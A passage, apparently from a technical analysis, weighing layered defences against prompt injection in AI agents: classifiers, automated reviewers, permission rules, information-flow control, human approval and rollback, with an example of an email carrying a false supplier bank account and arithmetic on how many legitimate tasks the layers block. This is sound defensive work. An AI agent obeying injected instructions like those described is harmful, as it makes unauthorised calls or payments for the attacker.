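| Human approval | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | About 16 to 39 seconds per decision |
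| Delay or rollback | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect | Limits | A wait of up to 48 hours, or 1% to 3% more task time |

Model training, an injection classifier and an automated reviewer all limit the calls outside the task that an injection can cause. Whether the classifier and reviewer are worth the money depends on how often the three defences fail together. A permission rule or information-flow control would add a different kind of protection. Neither would prevent the use of a stolen token, because the thief can contact the service directly, but narrow permissions on the token would limit what the thief could do.

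Information-flow control is the only layer that prevents a false value from reaching a necessary call, and it does so by refusing untrusted values. So when a supplier really has changed banks, someone still has to verify and accept the new account number. Adding another classifier can't replace that work, because the email may contain nothing that looks like an attack.

Layers can also block some of the same legitimate tasks. Suppose permission rules let an agent finish 79% of the tasks it otherwise could, and information-flow control lets it finish 92%. If the two block tasks independently, the agent finishes 0.79 × 0.92, or about 73%. If the permission rules already block every task that information-flow control blocks, it still finishes 79%. Considerable overlap seems likely, because both work poorly on tasks in which the agent learns what it needs only after reading outside text. The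 second layer would then block fewer additional tasks, though it would also stop fewer additional attacks if both layers miss the same ones.
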